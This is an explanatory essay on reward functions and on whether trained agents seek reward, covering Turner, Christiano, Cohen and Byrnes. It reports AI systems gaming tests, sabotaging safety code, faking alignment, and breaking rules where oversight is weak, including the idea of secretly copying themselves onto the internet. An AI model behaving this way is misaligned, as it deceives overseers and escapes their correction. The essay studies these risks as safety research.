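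In tests in small grid worlds, the agent avoided lava that had been absent from training, even when the designer had built no lava detector and the agent had to work from raw sensor readings. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings. An agent that took the reward literally went to squares that only one sensor identified as a target, while the new agent chose a target on which both sensors agreed.

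The method changes the agent but not the designer's class of reward functions. It also depends on which rewards the agent considers possible. If none of them penalises lava, the agent has no reason to avoid it. A very cautious agent has the opposite problem, because it is as unsure about a harmless wooden bridge that was absent from training as it is about lava.

Later proposals, such as the direct learning described by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, let evidence accumulate. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a designer could also correct the proxy while watching the agent work, and that the agent could learn from the environment itself what people want. They leave open the question of when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

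## Whether trained agents share the faults of optimal policies

The theorems about reward functions describe optimal policies, but developers train a policy instead of calculating the optimal one. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, let it act, and change the numbers slightly after each batch of rewards. The resulting policy may miss a harmful trick that an optimal policy would use, or do harm that the reward function gave it no incentive to do.

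### Turner's retraction

Turner withdrew his 2019 argument about camera images because it treats reward functions as specifying goals, which he now considers a misconception. He writes that in many cases a reward is more like a learning rate for a single piece of data. It sets how strongly the training algorithm reinforces what the network has just done.

He gives his reasons in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). There he makes the claim about AIXI more strongly, writing that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward function is something like a constant. But he considers this irrelevant in practice, because he knows of no real training method whose results approach AIXI as the method improves. He therefore still accepts the mathematics of optimal policies but disputes its use as a forecast.

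If Turner is right, it matters much less in practice whether any reward function has an optimal policy that does good. He argues that training will not produce an agent that maximises its objective, so he advises researchers to stop looking for one that would be safe to maximise and to ask instead how training can build good habits of thought.

### How a reward changes a network

Turner mainly has in mind *policy gradient* methods. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, and after the agent has acted, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters θ:

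change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. G is the total discounted reward that followed, and α is the learning rate. Actions followed by a high G become more probable. The reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, and the network never needs to receive it as an input.

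In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update to the robot's network. The update strengthens the computations active at the time, which are those for recognising and gripping rubbish. Later the robot may learn that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason why it would press the button itself, because training has never strengthened any computation aimed at pressing it. A robot that aims to clear rubbish would also predict that rewarding itself for pressing buttons would leave more rubbish on the floor.

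He accepts that a reward-seeking agent is possible. If a network already chooses actions because it predicts they will bring reward, each success strengthens that tendency. But he sees no particular reason to expect a network to do this early in training.

Theorems guarantee that some algorithms converge to an optimal policy under conditions that include thorough exploration. Turner replies that a real agent would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once.

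The parcel robot shows how much exploration matters. With γ above about 0.990, its optimal policy is to mount a photograph in front of its lens. Suppose this takes 50 particular actions in a row, and the untrained robot chooses each of them with probability one half. It then succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Even at a million attempts a second, the first success would take about 36 years on average. Until then, the training algorithm receives no reward from a photograph, while packing earns reward from the start, so the trained robot packs parcels even though packing is not optimal.

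Turner argues that although training still selects for high reward, it need not produce agents that seek reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, a robot that cares about putting rubbish in the bin does as well as one that cares about reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly care about other things.

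### Replies to Turner

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejects the premise that both kinds of agent do equally well. In the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that once agents understand the world well, one that chooses whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task. Lukas Finnveden adds that small differences between the reward and the task may be everywhere. For example, when people rate an agent's answers, the agent can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer they will rate highest.

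A slight advantage in reward can add up over many updates. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of a strategy by e^(0.1 × reward), and reward-seeking earns 0.01 more than doing the task. If reward-seeking starts with odds of one to a thousand, it becomes as likely as doing the task after about 6,900 updates, but if it starts with a probability of zero, it never appears. Christiano and Turner therefore disagree partly about whether reward-seeking thoughts arise often enough for training to strengthen them. The training method matters too. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI designs modelled on the brain, noted in the discussion that regularisation, which penalises some kinds of network, could favour a strategy that earns slightly less.

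Turner argued that an agent might protect its existing values by avoiding a tempting reward, because it foresees how the reward would change it, as people avoid a vice. Jacob Cannell objects that an agent able to predict this change can also predict the reward, and that a sensible planner would normally pursue it. The agent's choice then depends largely on whether it scores its plans by predicted reward or by something it learned to value earlier.

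In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to *model-free* policy gradient methods. Model-free methods learn directly which actions to favour, whereas *model-based* methods learn to predict the results of actions and use those predictions to plan. A parcel robot that plans could predict the effect of mounting a photograph without having done it, so the figure of 36 years would not apply to it.

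Even a network that does no explicit planning can respond to reward while it acts. The discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a game with two options, only one of which gives reward, and which one does so changes from time to time. A simple network needs retraining after every change. A network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input switches after perhaps five unrewarded choices, with no further training. This shows that training can produce a policy that uses reward as information, but not that the network would prefer reward to a completed task, because in this game they are the same thing.

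In his reply, given in an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen also treats reward as information. He argues that an agent that keeps meeting new video games has to find out what counts as success in each one, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can also interfere with whatever it observes. In Cohen's view, saying that an agent "just wants to win at chess" means that it has an enormous built-in bias towards one hypothesis about its reward. The formal argument by Cohen and colleagues assumes that the agent has no such bias. Cohen also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to.

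He also rejects the comparison with evolution. Evolution can test a trait only in real lives, and sperm banks have not existed long enough for it to adapt people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy on imagined cases, including cases that have never occurred. This removes much of the protection that Turner attributes to limited exploration.

Cohen's argument is strongest for agents that still receive a score, or something like one, while they work. A system that receives no rewards after training has none to watch, though Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use in some settings. A coding assistant that can read its test results is an intermediate case.

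Other critics accept most of the substance of Turner's argument. Richard Ngo thinks Turner greatly overstates the point and that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner believes. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, says the paper's argument already relied on the same understanding of training, and that whether to call reward an "objective" is a matter of terminology. De Font Reaulx describes a similar ambiguity in models of natural agents, where reward has to meet two opposing demands, supplying a simple signal for learning and being something the agent tries to achieve.

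### Byrnes's argument about undetected violations

Byrnes agrees that a trained agent will not necessarily try to maximise its reward, but he argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that a very large class of reward functions eventually produces dangerous agents. He calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on an agent's externally visible behaviour and the state of the world. Game scores are behaviorist, and so are the learned rewards of RLHF, because they rate the text a chatbot produces. Byrnes thinks the class includes almost every reward function in the literature.

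He uses *scheming* to mean pretending to cooperate while secretly looking for a chance to escape control or do something extremely harmful. He mainly discusses a future AI that learns and plans roughly as a human brain does. He expects the argument to apply equally to language models if most of their competence one day comes from reinforcement learning.

The argument has five steps:

1. An agent learns rules by sometimes breaking them and losing reward.
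2. Its overseers miss some violations, especially subtle and borderline ones, and the agent gains from these.
3. Reward therefore supports "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" consistently.
4. Over time, the agent's motivation shifts to the second.
5. The agent extends this from small violations to large ones, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet to gather money and power. A powerful copy outside would help with almost any goal.

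A numerical example shows why the third step is plausible. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to break a rule, and each violation brings a reward of 1 if nobody notices and a penalty if somebody does. Overseers would detect a violation with probability 0.95 in 90 of these cases, and with a much smaller probability in the other ten.

| Behaviour | Penalty 10, weak spots 1% | Penalty 100, weak spots 1% | Penalty 100, weak spots 0.1% |
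|---|---|---|---|
| Never break a rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break every rule | −841.6 | −8,545.6 | −8,536.5 |
| Break rules only in the weak spots | 8.9 | −0.1 | 9.0 |

In general, breaking a rule raises an agent's expected reward if the chance of detection is below 1/(1 + penalty). A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. To benefit, the agent has to recognise when detection is unlikely enough. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn this, since existing algorithms already learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

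Byrnes admits that his case for the fifth step is "not airtight", because reinforcement learning does not generally find the best possible policy. Like Turner's 2019 conclusion, his covers a whole class of reward functions, but he reaches it by reasoning about learning rather than optimality. The behaviorist class includes rewards on actions, so in a finite environment that the agent fully observes, some reward function in the class has an optimal policy that does good whenever some good policy is deterministic. Byrnes argues that overseers who miss some wrong actions cannot deliver the rewards that function specifies.

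Byrnes also uses a different standard of goodness. He counts an agent as a schemer if it would seize power given a safe opportunity, even if it never gets one and does nothing wrong. If no such opportunity arises in training, this agent earns exactly as much reward as an honest one.

Developers could set up fake opportunities to escape and penalise an agent that takes them. Byrnes supports this as a check but doubts that it would change what the agent wants. A prisoner who is caught and punished several times learns which escape attempts fail, but he still wants to leave.

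In his earlier *Self-dialogue* (2025), Byrnes considers another defence, similar to Turner's. An agent with good motives might avoid experiences that would corrupt them, as a person might avoid nicotine for fear of addiction. Byrnes thinks this defence fails for rule-breaking, because the agent has to break some rules to learn them, and it starts to profit from undetected violations long before it is clever enough to protect its good motives, if it ever has any.

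He does not claim that RLHF already makes chatbots want to escape. Most of their abilities come from learning to predict text, and developers limit how much RLHF changes them. He worries more about heavy training on tasks that a computer can check, because models trained this way have often lied and cheated.

### Objections to Byrnes

Rohin Shah objects that developers base rewards on what an agent did over some limited period, so training should favour a secret grab for power only if it pays off within that period, which is currently short. He concludes that Byrnes should say scheming *might* happen, not that behaviorist rewards are doomed. Another commenter expects the period to grow to a year or more as developers give AI systems longer tasks. Byrnes replies that an agent's plans can extend far beyond its training, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career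 plan.

Shah also argues that overseers need only be good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them, and that AI assistants might help them keep up as agents improve. The numerical example supports him, since with a penalty of 10, breaking a rule never raises the agent's expected reward if the chance of detection is at least 9.1 per cent everywhere. Byrnes had emphasised a smooth path from flattery to manipulation and worse, but after this exchange he conceded that assistants might stop an agent from going far along it.

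Byrnes maintains that the agent would still *want* to escape, and compares it to a child who enjoys climbing and would like to go to outer space. Parents can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but they would have to stop every climb to prevent the wish. The analogy illustrates the fifth step but does not prove it. A child who gets away with taking biscuits does not usually grow up wanting to rob banks, though Byrnes would say this is because human rewards are not behaviorist.

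One commenter suggests that the reward function should estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its estimate of how good an outcome is. An agent would then avoid strange plans until it had found a safe way to learn more about them. This should help with plans that look unfamiliar, but it is less likely to help with a well-made lie, which may look ordinary and so get a low uncertainty estimate.

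### Rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts

As an alternative, Byrnes proposes reward functions that depend on what happens inside the agent. A few already exist, such as rewards for curiosity, but he thinks curiosity makes the problem harder. He bases his proposal on human social instinct, which he discusses in *Reward Function Design* (2025).

One of Byrnes's examples is a person who sees a large spider. Closing their eyes doesn't end the fear, because the brain's reward system also responds to the *thought* of a spider nearby. If it responded only to the sight of one, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes believes that pride works similarly. People constantly imagine how their friends would see them, and this feels good or bad even when no friend is watching.

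He applies this to a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens and give his wife a small bubble tea. He would not press it, even though nobody would ever find out. A behaviorist reward could not penalise an act that nobody ever detects, but a reward based on thoughts could penalise the agent as soon as it considers pressing the button.

Such rewards fall outside the usual classes, even the class of rewards on whole histories, unless the designer counts the agent's thoughts as part of the state of the world. Byrnes does not yet have a design. One commenter argues that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity just as it learns to fake good behaviour. Byrnes partly agrees, and accepts that his argument applies to at least some rewards of this kind. Similarly, penalising a language model's visible reasoning can hide misbehaviour instead of removing it.

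Developers could also stop changing an agent's motives before they fit the reward function too closely, which might prevent the agent from exploiting the function's errors. But the motives would then depend on the order in which the agent learned things, and the agent might apply them badly in new situations. Byrnes thinks just stopping at a fixed time is too crude.

### Evidence from models that cheat

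If a trained model misbehaves and earns more reward than any good policy could, its behaviour shows that every optimal policy for that reward function is bad. OpenAI's boat scored higher than human players by going in circles, but this alone does not show that every optimal policy is bad, because a boat that races properly might score even higher.

Coding tasks allow a firmer conclusion. If passing all the tests earns the maximum reward of 1, a trick that always passes them is optimal, so the reward function has a bad optimal policy. Honest work is also optimal if it always passes, but not if some tasks are too hard. The reward function may simply be misspecified, though, and no number of such cases can show that a class of reward functions contains no good one. Good behaviour by a trained model is also weak evidence that optimal policies are good, since the model may never have tried the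 trick that an optimal policy would use.

Anthropic studied the effects of such tricks in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through extra training documents or instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were open to cheating. In one trick, the program stops early and reports success, so the tests appear to pass.

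The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning involved pretending to share its developers' aims. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversations but left problems in tasks where it acted more independently. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, though it still cheated.

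Optimality can explain the cheating but not the sabotage, which earned nothing in training. The result fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these may affect behaviour elsewhere. It also shows that his account is not necessarily reassuring. The result gives some support to Byrnes's claim that small violations can lead to larger ones. But the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so their figures do not measure how often this happens in normal training. The effect of permitting the cheating also counts against a simple version of Byrnes's argument, because the tests rewarded the same trick whether or not it was permitted.

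Cheating can also distort measurements of a model's abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, so the cheating was substantial, but this ratio is not a rate of cheating. It also does not show whether the model was after a high score, had picked up a habit in training, or had some other motive.

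### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* examines which motives could lead to behaviour that training rewards. The analysis is conceptual and contains no measurements, although it mentions signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models. It describes reward-seeking as one member of a larger family:

- An agent may seek reward over the whole *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward.
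- It may care only about the *return* on its current action, which is the total discounted reward from that step on.
- It may seek influence, by trying to remain the model that developers deploy, even at the cost of reward.

A schemer, by contrast, wants influence as a means to some further goal. A collection of narrower habits could also produce the same behaviour. All of these agents can do about equally well in training, so developers cannot tell from high reward which one they have.

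The first two agents behave identically if the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, because the return on every action then equals the reward for the episode. They may differ when rewards arrive at several points. Episode length also matters. An agent that seeks reward for a short task gains little from a takeover that would take months, but it could gain more if it regards its entire deployment as one episode.

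Redwood Research proposes *honest tests* to find reward-seekers. Developers give a model real control over its own training in an isolated setting, tell it that it has this control, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should do so even if it expects the developers to reject the model afterwards. An influence-seeker should decline because it wants to be deployed.

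Such tests work only if the model believes the offer. If developers train the model until it passes, a reward-seeker may learn not to believe such offers, or training may replace it with an influence-seeker or a schemer that is harder to detect. If developers do not train against the test, they may keep finding the same problem in each new model, and Redwood Research fears that competition will push some of them to take the risk.
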